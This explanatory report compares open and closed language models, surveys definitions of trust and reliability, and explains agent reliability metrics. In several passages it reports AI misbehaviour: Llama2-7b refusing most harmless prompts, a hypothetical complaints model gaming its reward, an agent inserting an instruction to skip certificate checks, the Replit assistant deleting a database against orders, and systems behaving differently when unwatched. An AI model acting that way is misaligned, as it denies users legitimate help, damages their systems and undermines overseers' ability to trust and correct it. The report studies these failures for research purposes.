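# Studying the trustworthiness and reliability of large language models: open, interdisciplinary research and closed development compared

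## What makes a language model open or closed?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text and then produces text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products that companies have built around these models. Researchers disagree about who should study whether people can depend on the models, and what access that work requires. Some favour open research, in which models, data and methods are public and several disciplines take part. Others point out that the companies that keep their models private have the strongest systems, the most computing power and the records of real use. Both groups use the words "open" and "closed", which have several meanings, and readers need to know how developers build a model to understand the differences.

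### How developers build and serve a model

Developers start by collecting text from across the internet. They remove duplicates and some of the harmful material, then put the rest into a form that a neural network can process. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number, and these numbers are the model's weights.

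In the first stage of training, pre-training, the network predicts the next word in many passages, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when a prediction is wrong. This stage takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research with an advisory panel from more than thirty countries and international organisations. They estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

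The result is a "base model". For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Other software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A base model only continues text, so if a user types a question, it may answer or it may go on with more questions of the same sort.

A second stage, post-training, makes the base model more useful. Developers train it further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. For mathematics and computer code, a program can often check the result, so developers reward correct answers directly. Other language models now write part of the text used in this stage. The training pipeline is the code, settings and procedures that developers use to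 turn raw data into finished weights.

Anyone with a copy of the weights, the code to run them and enough hardware can run the model. Most users never do this, and instead use the model through a product that contains much more than the model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists other things that a company may add. One is a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the user's first message and usually keeps hidden. A system may also have filters that block certain outputs, a memory of earlier conversations, and "reasoning" text that the model produces before its answer and that the user does not see.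 Some systems pass sums to a calculator, which makes them better at arithmetic than the model alone.

Instead of using the chat window, programmers can send requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API). The weights still stay on the company's computers, and the company may keep some of its own components between the request and the model.

### Separate choices about weights, data and pipeline

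A developer can publish a model's weights, data or pipeline without publishing the others. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) define each separately in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, an analysis of how transparency affects security. With open weights, anyone can download, run, inspect and alter the finished model. Open data covers the text from every stage of training, including text that another model wrote, along with an account of how the developers generated that text. An open pipeline includes at least the documentation and the code for processing the data and for training, evaluating and running the model. Some developers add training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from partway through training. Zingg and colleagues found no consensus on how much of this a developer must publish before the pipeline counts as open.

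Three yes-or-no choices allow eight combinations. Developers of well-known models use five of them, going by the examples that Zingg and colleagues gathered in October 2026:

| What the developer publishes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing | OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini 3, xAI's Grok 4 |
| Weights | Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Moonshot's Kimi K2, Meta's Llama 4, Google's Gemma 4 |
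| Weights and data | Zyphra's Zamba2, Singapore's SEA-LION v1 |
| Weights and pipeline | Spain's ALIA |
| Weights, data and pipeline | Ai2's OLMo, Switzerland's Apertus 1.5, Stanford's Marin, EleutherAI's Pythia |
| Data or pipeline, without weights | No notable example |

The models in the first row are closed. Open-weight models have weights that anyone can download, and fully open models also come with their pipeline and all or most of their data. The fully open group is small, and universities and non-profit organisations develop many of the models in it. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* with the computing centre CSCS. In November 2025, Ai2, a non-profit laboratory in the United States, published what it calls the "entire model flow" of *Olmo 3*, so that outsiders can trace the model back to its training data. On 30 November 2026,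 Ai2 announced a further week of fully open releases.

Some models don't fit neatly into one row of the table. Zingg and colleagues count NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 as fully transparent, though they note that NVIDIA holds back some data it has no right to redistribute. Lambert (2026), a researcher who helped to build OLMo, uses Nemotron as the prime example of a model between open weights and open source in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard. AI World's *The new engines of Open Source AI* (2026) names Google's Gemma among the few "credibly fully-open options", but Zingg and colleagues put it with Llama and Qwen because Google publishes neither the data nor the pipeline of Gemma 4. On their definitions, that is clearly the right row. Openness can also change between versions of a model. The first version of SEA-LION came with its data, but the third, which its makers built on top of Llama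 and Gemma, did not.

Closed models also differ in how much access they allow. Bengio and colleagues distinguish between models that outsiders cannot use at all, models that a company offers only through an app, and models available through an API. OpenAI's API also lets customers train GPT-5 on their own examples, without giving them the weights.

A downloaded model also comes with a licence, and the terms vary. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence and Qwen the Apache 2.0 licence, both of which let people use, change and sell the model with few restrictions. Moonshot requires firms that sell access to Kimi K3 to make a separate agreement with it once they pass a $20 million threshold. Meta asks those who build on Llama 4 to display the words "Built with Llama". Lambert, who compares these terms, adds that courts have not yet tested many of them.

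### Most "open" models are open-weight models

Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". In software, the term means that the human-readable code is public, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Weights are a poor match for source code, because people don't write them and can't tell from them how the developers produced the model.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, has also written a definition of open source AI. Developers must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", meaning a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They may withhold training data that they cannot share. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that this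 exception remains contested, and Zingg and colleagues reject it as too loose.

Few prominent releases meet even the looser standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Initiative's definition and found that none supplied the required account of the data. Zingg and colleagues likewise conclude, from earlier studies that measured openness, that most models whose makers claim transparency are only open-weight. Critics call it "open-washing" when developers take credit for openness but publish only the weights, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a guide for social scientists, repeats the term.

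Usage has moved in the same direction. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed five years of download records from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, the first year in which models without disclosed data overtook those that meet the Initiative's definition. The records also cover models other than language models, such as image generators, and they show what people download, which may differ from what developers release.

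### From research models to products

Openness was once closer to the norm. Michaelov and colleagues describe Google's BERT and T5, which researchers widely adopted around 2020, as primarily scientific objects. The most popular models on Hugging Face before late 2022 were small by today's standards, averaging 217 million weights, and many people used them to classify or search text rather than write it.

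In 2019, OpenAI broke with the custom of sharing models openly. A news report from that year, quoted in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, remarked that OpenAI would share neither the training dataset nor all of the code for GPT-2, unlike the makers of most earlier milestones. It did release the model's weights. In 2020, it gave outsiders access to GPT-3 only through an API. ChatGPT and its rivals followed, and as the models became competing products, their makers disclosed less and less about them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to the companies' desire to keep a competitive edge, and describes the fully open models BLOOM (2022), Pythia (2023) and OLMo (2024) as the scientific community's response.

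Companies meanwhile kept releasing only the weights of their models. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since GPT-2. Chinese developers have become especially important here. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, Longpre and colleagues attribute 17.1% of downloads to China and 15.8% to the United States. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed models by the measure used in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

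### Open models, published research and academic researchers

Whether a model is open or closed is a separate question from whether the research is published or secret, and from whether a university or a company did the work. The three are easy to confuse, but open models, published research and universities often do not go together, nor do closed models, secrecy and companies.

A developer can publish research on a model and still keep the model closed, as OpenAI did when it described GPT-3 in a paper at a leading machine-learning conference without releasing the weights. Companies still publish a great deal. NVIDIA alone had 70 papers at one major conference in 2026 and 74 at another, according to a count by AI World, whose research programme NVIDIA supports. It is just as ordinary for a firm to download an open-weight model, train it further on its own records, test it for months and publish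 nothing about how it behaved.

A researcher's employer also doesn't determine whether the researcher works on or releases open or closed models. AI World lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and NVIDIA among the largest contributors to Hugging Face in the first half of 2026. This measure is rough because it counts repositories, which may hold a new model, a variant of an old one or a set of test questions. But large companies clearly do release open models, sometimes alongside closed ones. Google, for example, makes both Gemma, which is open, and Gemini, which is closed. Apple has even made a fully open model, OpenELM.

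Michaelov and colleagues cite several literature surveys showing that academics commonly use closed models in their research, and increasingly so in many fields. Research venues have hardly begun to regulate the practice. The only policy Michaelov and colleagues knew of comes from ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review service for computational linguistics, which tells reviewers not to ask for comparisons with closed models.

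Some projects are partly open and partly closed. The download study by Longpre and colleagues had authors at MIT, other universities and Hugging Face. They used the company's internal records, which are more precise than its public figures, and then released the complete dataset.

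## What does it mean to call a model trustworthy or reliable?

Researchers who study language models mostly treat reliability as a narrower idea than trustworthiness, although people often use the two words interchangeably. In this research, reliability means doing a task correctly and dependably, while trustworthiness also includes matters such as privacy, fairness and safety. Philosophers instead distinguish relying on a thing from trusting a person, and some conclude from this that no AI system can be trustworthy.

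### Relying on a thing and trusting a person

Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting other people differs from merely relying on them because it means counting on their good will. In one of her examples, customers of a shop where somebody has poisoned the food may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can rely on fear of the security guards to keep the poisoner away, but they no longer trust the people around them. Baier also mentions Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used the philosopher's regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them.

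Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a person who relies on a chair not to give way but does not trust it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who monitors and constrains other people may rely on them but does not trust them, because they get no chance to prove themselves. By that standard, a company that filters every output of a model relies on the model without trusting it.

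*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies the distinction to AI. In 2019, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had called for AI that people can trust, meaning both the technology and the organisations behind it. Ryan tests this idea against three accounts of trust. In all three, a person who trusts another party is confident that it will do something, believes it is competent to do so, and is vulnerable if it does not. The rational account requires only this and treats trust as a prediction from past behaviour. The affective account adds that the other party acts out of good will. The normative account adds that the other party has a commitment and can be blamed for breaking it.

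Ryan argues that AI can meet the shared conditions but feels no good will and cannot bear responsibility. It therefore satisfies only the rational account, which in Ryan's view describes reliance rather than trust. To show that predictability is not enough for trust, Ryan borrows the case of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can predict his behavior, so he is reliable, but he is not trustworthy.

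Ryan's concern is partly practical, because calling the technology trustworthy makes it easier for its makers to blame it for failures. Other philosophers have suggested that people can trust a whole network of humans, companies and software, such as the one behind an eBay auction. Ryan replies that buyers trust the company and its staff, and only rely on the website. The argument covers "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and was made before general-purpose chatbots were common. But it depends on whether a system has feelings and can be held responsible, and a wider range of skills does not by itself change that.

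### Trustworthy for a stated use

One can accept all of this and still call a model trustworthy, as long as the word means only that people have good reason to rely on the model for a particular purpose. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) developed a version of this idea that they deliberately separated from the sociologists' notion of trustworthiness. In their account, a user always trusts a model to do something specific, which they call a contract. One contract might be that a credit-scoring model predicts defaults correctly, and another that it does not discriminate by race. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can maintain that contract. The contract must be explicit and include the context, because a medical model may do well on cases like those in its training data and badly on unusual ones.

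Suppose a credit-scoring model answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time. Nobody should trust it to be right in general. Now suppose an analysis finds that most of its errors concern one group of applicants and that it is usually right about the rest. Its accuracy has not changed, but a loan officer can now rely on it for the other applicants, because the analysis shows which answers are likely to be right and an average score does not.

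Users can also trust a good model for bad reasons. Jacovi and colleagues call trust "warranted" only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and they propose an experiment to test this. Researchers measure how much users trust a model, make the model better or worse, and measure their trust again. If the users' trust does not change, it came from something else, such as a polished interface. In an earlier experiment they cite, even data scientists developed unwarranted trust.

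Evidence for warranted trust can come from the model's reasoning, if users understand it and it matches their idea of good reasoning. It can also come from the model's behaviour. In that case users are trusting the evaluation, and the test cases have to resemble those the model will handle later. Jacovi and colleagues regard records of real use as the most realistic evidence. Researchers cannot control what those records contain, but they can design a test set around one contract. The companies that run closed models hold the records of real use, so outsiders mostly depend on test sets.

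The contractual account keeps responsibility with the developer, as Ryan wants. Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies that the developer has an obligation. A recent survey of AI systems that revise themselves, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), likewise considers a system trustworthy if relying on it for its intended use is justified. Reliability is one property that can justify this reliance. A reliable system behaves the same way on a given task each time and under small changes, and its failures are foreseeable and limited.

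### Three lists of what trustworthiness includes

Defining trustworthiness as justified reliance leaves open which properties to test, and several groups have proposed lists. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in 2023. In *Trustworthy LLMs* (2023), Liu, Yao and colleagues at ByteDance proposed seven categories for language models, with 29 subcategories. They considered how many applications each kind of failure would harm and how badly, and they do not claim that their list is complete. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *TrustLLM* (2024), reviewed 600 papers and arrived at eight dimensions.

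| Framework | What it includes | Where reliability sits |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; fairness | In the first characteristic, together with validity |
| Liu and colleagues | Reliability; safety; fairness; resistance to misuse; explainability and reasoning; social norms; robustness | A category of its own, listed first |
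| Sun and colleagues | Truthfulness; safety; fairness; robustness; privacy; machine ethics; transparency; accountability | No dimension of its own; mostly under truthfulness and robustness |

All three lists include safety, fairness, privacy and some way for people to understand the system, although Liu and colleagues put privacy under safety. But the same word can cover different tests. Liu and colleagues count resistance to deliberate attacks as robustness, whereas Sun and colleagues put it under safety and reserve robustness for ordinary use, such as messy input or unfamiliar kinds of task. A model that handles messy input well but is vulnerable to attacks would do well on robustness in Sun and colleagues' framework and badly in Liu and colleagues'.

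Definitions of accountability differ more deeply. Pu and colleagues, drawing on NIST and other frameworks, understand it as clearly assigned responsibility for decisions, along with arrangements for audits and redress, all of which are things that organisations do. Sun and colleagues also want the models themselves to explain and justify their behaviour, because they think accountability is a virtue in people and should be one in language models. Ryan warns against this step. A model that produces an explanation still cannot compensate anyone or be dismissed from a job.

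Researchers do not agree on where reliability fits within trustworthiness. Liu and colleagues put it first because unreliable output would damage almost every application, except perhaps creative writing. They define reliable output as correct, truthful and consistent, with proper confidence. They list five ways output can fail to meet this standard: misinformation, hallucination (made-up content), inconsistency, miscalibration (confidence that does not match accuracy) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). As an example of inconsistency, they report that in June 2023 ChatGPT gave 8,900 as the answer to 300 + 200 × 190, but reached the correct answer, 38,300, when the user asked it to show its steps.

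NIST pairs reliability with validity, which is whether a system meets the requirements of its intended use. Sun and colleagues test hallucination and sycophancy as parts of truthfulness. An invented fact is therefore a reliability failure in NIST's framework but a truthfulness failure in theirs, so anyone who compares results across studies has to check what each study tested as well as what it calls the category.

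### Eighteen definitions

In *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how widely the definitions vary. They searched Web of Science, a database of mostly peer-reviewed research, for publications that mentioned language models or generative AI together with trust or ethics. They found 2,006 publications from 2019 to early 2025 and mapped them with software that traces keywords and citations. The field grew from 3 articles in 2019 to 1,434 in 2024. They then selected the 68 papers with a form of the word "trust" in the abstract for manual review.

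Only 18 of the 68 papers defined trust or trustworthiness, several of them only by implication. The researchers set the other 50 aside, some because they were behind a paywall and others because they had a different focus. In the 18 papers, the terms most often linked with trustworthiness were transparency (12 mentions), explainability (9) and reliability (9). Six of the papers built on a 1995 model of trust within organisations, which divides trust into ability, benevolence and integrity. Benevolence resembles Baier's good will, and one of the six papers warns that applying it to technology treats the technology as human.

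The number 18 somewhat overstates the disagreement, because some entries define trust, an attitude of the user, and others define trustworthiness, a property of the system. One defines trust as believing that a statement is accurate, while another describes a system that can withstand hostile conditions. Both could be right, because they define different things. One entry criticises the term "trustworthy AI" and offers no definition. The search also left out preprints (papers posted online before peer review), where much of the work on language models first appears. Still, 50 of the 68 papers yielded no usable definition, which is good evidence that researchers use the word loosely.

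### Can one score sum up trustworthiness?

A trustworthiness score is much easier to interpret for a single contract than for a model overall. *Trust in AI* (2022) defines a "contractual trustworthiness score" as the likelihood that a model will succeed on one stated contract, given the available evidence. The score is partly subjective, since evaluators with different evidence may arrive at different numbers, but it is clear what they are estimating.

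A single overall score for trustworthiness has some merit. Sun and colleagues tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets and found that more capable models tended to be more trustworthy. Their trustworthiness rankings often resembled public rankings of how useful the models were. If all the dimensions of trustworthiness rose and fell together, averaging them would lose little information.

A model can do well on one dimension of trustworthiness and poorly on another. Llama2-7b, a small open-weight model from Meta, refused to respond to 57% of harmless prompts. Refusing this often improves results on many safety tests, because the model seldom helps with anything dangerous, but it also makes the model useless for a large share of legitimate requests.

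Sun and colleagues' benchmark does penalise some of this behaviour, through a test for "exaggerated safety". But it rewards refusals on moral dilemmas with no clear answer, where the Llama2 models refused 99.9% of the time and most others less than 70%. Whether a refusal is good or bad depends on the request, so an overall refusal rate cannot show whether a model refuses appropriately.

Models that are not especially cautious can also do well on one test and badly on another, a difference that an average score would hide. Oasst-12b was one of the few models to treat people fairly in a test about the salaries of people with different characteristics. But on questions about the proper use of private information, its judgements correlated negatively with those of human raters, while the best model reached a correlation of 0.665.

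Another problem is that the ranking of two models can depend entirely on the weights given to safety and reliability. Suppose model A scores 90 for safety and 60 for reliability, and model B scores 60 and 90. If safety has weight *w* and reliability has weight 1 − *w*, A's total is 60 + 30*w* and B's is 90 − 30*w*. A ranks higher when *w* is above one half, and B ranks higher when it is below. Sensible weights depend on the use, so a homework helper for children and a tool that sorts invoices for an accountant need different ones.

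Conflicts can arise even within one dimension. Jacovi and colleagues point out that fairness has several formal measures, including equal rates of favourable decisions and equal rates of error across groups, and that no system can satisfy them all. Using a single fairness score therefore means deciding which kind of fairness matters.

*Trust in AI* recommends combining the scores for many contracts with an analysis of the risks and consequences to decide how closely people should supervise the model. It refers to a ten-level scale of automation, from human oversight to full independence. This seems a better use of the scores than ranking models, because a model may be fit to draft letters on its own but still need a person to check them before it sends them.

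### Reliability and alignment

Most of these definitions come from research on current models. Researchers in this area study how often a particular model fails at a particular task, whether it fails in the same way twice, whether users can spot the failures, and who bears the consequences. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025), from an interdisciplinary group at the University of Michigan, is a good example. Carson, Luong and Seifert cite a 2024 comparison of chatbots in which between 30% and 90% of the references to scientific papers contained errors, and they mention lawyers who submitted court filings full of invented citations. They recommend "hopeful skepticism" in place of trust.

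Alignment is the problem of getting AI to pursue what people intend. Researchers disagree about how it relates to trustworthiness. Liu and colleagues use the two words almost interchangeably and call their list of trustworthiness categories a taxonomy of alignment. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, make alignment one of nine topics. They also separate reliability from responsibility, which they define as behaviour in line with ethical principles and society's values. Pu and colleagues group value alignment with behavioural safety and put reliability in a separate group.

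Keeping the two apart lets us describe a system that is reliable but misaligned. For example, a company might train a model to handle complaints and reward it for closing them quickly. The model might learn to close every complaint with a polite form letter, however the complaint is worded. It might also put the chance of a case closing within a minute at 98%, and be right about that rate. This model would pass tests of consistency, robustness and calibration without solving the customers' problems.

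Whether this model counts as reliable depends on how the tester describes its task. Yang and colleagues define reliability as performing "intended functions" accurately, consistently and robustly. The company presumably intended the model to help its customers, so the model fails by that definition. But if the tester's scoring rule also measures how fast complaints close, the test repeats the mistake made in training and cannot reveal it. The reverse case, in which a model is trained for the right goal but still makes errors, is more familiar.

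Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which something close to the complaints example happened. One agent, a language model that carries out tasks in several steps with tools, revised the instructions of another to improve its results on programming tasks. The researchers had planted tasks with self-signed security certificates, which a program should not normally accept without further checks. The first agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and consistently wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean set of tasks.

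Researchers can observe present failures, for example by counting invented citations or checking a sum against the right answer, which is one reason to start with them. These failures also affect people who are using the systems now, many of whom cannot check the output themselves. Ryan's argument about responsibility supports the same priority, since it concerns what companies release and should answer for rather than what the software might "want". Methods developed on current models may also help later, because a researcher who cannot measure whether a model is consistent is unlikely to be able to measure what it is pursuing.

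The opposing case is that this work may miss the larger risk. Many present failures are failures of ability, and if trustworthiness scores tend to rise with general ability, as Sun and colleagues found, some of those failures should shrink as models improve. Greater ability does not correct a wrong goal in the same way, and it makes a system better at pursuing that goal. Pu and colleagues add that a check on one version does not cover the next, because an update can raise a system's scores while weakening its safety. A system that revises how it improves itself may also undo the checks people placed on it. They separate what researchers have shown in such systems from evidence about related ones and from arguments about the future.

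Developers can partly address this worry by retesting each new version, but retesting helps only if a system behaves in the test as it will in use. Ryan's employer behaves well only while he fears sanctions, so his staff could record years of perfect behaviour and still not know what he would do if the sanctions went away. Similarly, tests of current models provide good evidence about conditions like those in the test, but much weaker evidence about a more capable system with more freedom to act and fewer people watching it.

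## How is reliability measured, and how reliable are current models?

Most benchmarks report a model's accuracy, the share of tasks it gets right, usually on one attempt at each. An accuracy of 90% doesn't show whether the model would get the same tasks right again, or how much damage it would do when it fails. In 2025, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) point out that agents like this one had looked capable in internal tests, and propose twelve measures of reliability that could have given some warning.

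### Methods from safety engineering

Engineers who certify aircraft, reactors and cars consider more than average performance. Their standards limit how much a system's behaviour may vary and how often it may fail badly. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed practice in several of these industries and found that four concerns recurred.

| Dimension | Question about an AI agent | Example from engineering |
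|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does it behave the same way when nothing has changed? | US aviation rules require flight-critical software to run deterministically |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Manufacturers test aircraft sensors in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration |
| Predictability | Can it recognise when it is likely to fail? | Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways in which a reactor could fail |
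| Safety | How bad are its failures? | US aviation authorities aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours |

"Safety" here refers only to the harm an agent does when it fails at legitimate work, not to deliberate attacks or whether the agent has the right goals.

Reliability engineers define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. AI researchers cannot yet apply this definition, because calculating that probability requires knowing what counts as a failure and what demands the system will face. Neither is clear for an agent that may visit any web page, or that may reach the right result by breaking a rule. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat their measures as a working substitute. They note that software engineers also counted defects for years before they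 had a formal theory of software reliability.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, are more confident that the older methods carry over. They argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. Some familiar terms need new meanings. A "repair" may be a round of retraining, and engineers may have to measure use in tool calls or hours of work rather than the miles they would count for a car. Measuring use matters because nobody can calculate a failure rate from the many published stories of AI failures without knowing how often people used the systems. Pan and colleagues would also retest a system when only its instructions or tools have changed.

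### Two agents that both score 80%

To measure consistency, researchers run an agent on the same task several times. Let *p* be the share of runs in which it succeeds at that task. The outcome consistency of the agent is the average, over all tasks, of

(2*p* − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), or (2*p* − 1)². An agent scores 1 on a task it always solves or always fails, and 0 on a task it solves half the time. Four outside readers found and reported a mistake in this calculation in an earlier version of the paper.

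Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times. The steady agent solves the same eight tasks on every run and never solves the other two. The erratic agent solves each task in four of its five attempts. Both have an accuracy of 80%. For the steady agent, the success rate *p* is 1 or 0 on every task, so its consistency is 1. For the erratic agent, *p* is always 0.8, so its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

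If each agent then makes five more attempts at one of the ten tasks, picked at random, the steady agent has an 80% chance of getting a task it can do and therefore succeeding every time. If the erratic agent's attempts are independent, it has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of succeeding all five times and a 0.03% chance (0.2⁵) of failing all five.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
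| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Chance of at least one success in five attempts | 80% | 99.97% |
| Chance of five successes in a row | 80% | 32.8% |

Researchers call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts pass@k, and the chance that all *k* attempts succeed pass^k. Pass@k matters more to a programmer who can test each attempt automatically. The programmer would prefer an agent that fails erratically, because one of its first few attempts will almost certainly pass. Pass^k matters more to an airline that lets an agent issue refunds without such a check. The airline would do better with an agent that fails only on certain kinds of request, since its staff can find out which ones and handle those themselves.

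Consistency alone doesn't measure quality, because an agent that fails every task also scores 1. Five runs also tend to overestimate consistency, because a few results in a row can match by chance. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would score 0.49 on average in a five-run test, and its average would approach 0.36 only with many more runs.

Rabanser and colleagues also measure how consistently an agent takes the same actions in the same order, which matters to anyone who has to audit its work, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money on each run. An agent that costs fifty times as much on one run as on the next is hard to budget for, even if both runs succeed.

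### Rephrased instructions, stated confidence and harm

Prompt robustness is the agent's accuracy on reworded instructions divided by its accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1:

prompt robustness = min(accuracy on rephrased tasks ÷ accuracy on original tasks, 1)

If accuracy drops from 60% to 48%, the score is 0.8. The researchers use similar ratios for robustness to faults, such as a tool that times out, and to changes in the environment, such as a database that returns dates in a new format. A ratio of averages can hide changes on individual tasks. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its score is still 1.

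For predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded, on a scale from 0 to 100. They sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of tasks the agent actually solved:

calibration = 1 − Σ (share of tasks in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

An agent that reports 90% confidence on a group of tasks and solves 55% of them has a gap of 0.35 in that bin. Good calibration does not guarantee that the confidence is useful. For example, suppose two code reviewers are both right 70% of the time. The first reports 70% confidence in every review. Its calibration score is 1, the maximum, but nobody can use its confidence to decide which reviews to check. The second reports 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Its calibration score is lower,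 at 0.875, but a user who checked every review with confidence below 50% would catch all its mistakes.

The Brier score captures this difference. With *c* for the stated confidence and *y* for the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), it is

Brier score = 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

The first reviewer gets 0.79 and the second gets 0.97. An agent cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating its chance of success. If its true chance of success is *q*, the expected value of (*c* − *y*)² is (*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The agent can change only the first term, which is zero when it reports exactly *q*.

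The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

The rules for a customer-service agent include checking the caller's identity and refunding the correct amount. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score used as the measure of predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because rare disasters disappear in an average. An agent that behaves well in 99 tasks out of 100 and does the most serious kind of harm in the other one gets a safety score of 0.99. If it scored 0.70 on each of the other dimensions, including safety would raise its overall score from 0.70 to 0.77. They prefer to treat safety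 as a separate condition that an agent must meet. The safety score has a milder form of the same problem, since an agent that commits a minor violation in four tasks out of 100 also gets 0.99, so it helps that they also report the frequency and severity of violations separately.

### Fifteen models over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, came out in early 2024, and the newest, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out in spring 2026. All 15 are closed, so the results cannot show whether open models are more or less reliable. OpenAI and Google contributed computing credits to the study.

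The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, each with a short answer that a program can check. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline and deals with a simulated customer, and it succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state. Another team had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

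Each agent attempted every task five times. It then received five rewordings of each instruction, which used typos and sentence fragments to imitate real users. In other runs, the researchers made tool calls fail with 20% probability, or renamed fields and changed date formats. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the rewordings and judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's customer-service tasks leave fewer ways to go wrong, though they don't rule out other explanations.

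Calibration improved more than most other measures. Older models often reported high confidence on tasks they had failed, while the confidence of newer ones, especially Claude models, was closer to their actual success rates. However, nearly all the agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Matching confidence to the average success rate is also easier than identifying which answers are wrong. On GAIA, the ability to distinguish successes from failures did not improve much, and it got worse in some of the latest models. On τ-bench it generally improved, but for most models, keeping only the most confident answers would have worked no better than choosing answers at random.

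Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and serious violations were rare. Tool failures and format changes caused little trouble for most agents, old or new.

Consistency stayed low. Agents often failed on one run at a task they had solved on another, and even when they chose similar actions, they took them in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem. Oddly, agents recovered well from broken tools but still struggled with reworded requests, mainly on GAIA. An airline agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few possible actions, whereas an agent searching the web may start on the wrong search and never correct it.

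Excluding the faulty airline tasks affected accuracy and also improved most agents' calibration. When an answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident. Other questions about whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure belong to the study of testing in general.

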